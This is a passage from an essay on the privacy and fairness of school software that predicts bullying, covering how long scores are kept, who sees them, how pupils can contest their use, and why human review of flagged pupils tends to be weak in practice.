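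Scores should also expire, since children's roles in bullying change from year to year. The school could delete them at the end of each school year and keep only a record that a meeting took place, if the pupil accepted one. The company should delete its copies at the same time and confirm that it has done so. Anything a pupil discloses about abuse or suicidal thoughts belongs in the safeguarding file, under that file's rules, and the school should warn pupils of this before they answer.

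Access to the results is harder to settle, because a pupil and her parents may both have a right to see them. Where the law allows, the counsellor should show the pupil her result first, so that she does not learn of it from an angry parent. The counsellor should also explain the result and ask what she would like her parents to know. The school could tell the parents that it has offered a meeting without showing them which answers led to it.

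A pupil can easily contest a record of a bullying incident that never happened, but she cannot disprove a prediction about next year. The school should therefore also let her contest how the prediction is used. Without giving a reason, she should be able to decline a meeting arranged because of her score, ask for the score to be deleted or add her own account to the file.

Schools are likely to promise human review as a safeguard but unlikely to have enough time for it. A model that performed as well as the best regression described earlier would flag about 368 pupils in a school of 1,000. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 61 hours, and a reviewer in a hurry will tend to approve whatever the software suggests. The reviewer should read each pupil's answers before seeing the score, be free to overrule it, and record how often she does. If she never overrules it, she is probably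 not reviewing the cases properly. She should also check some of the pupils the software did not flag, because they have no flag to contest.
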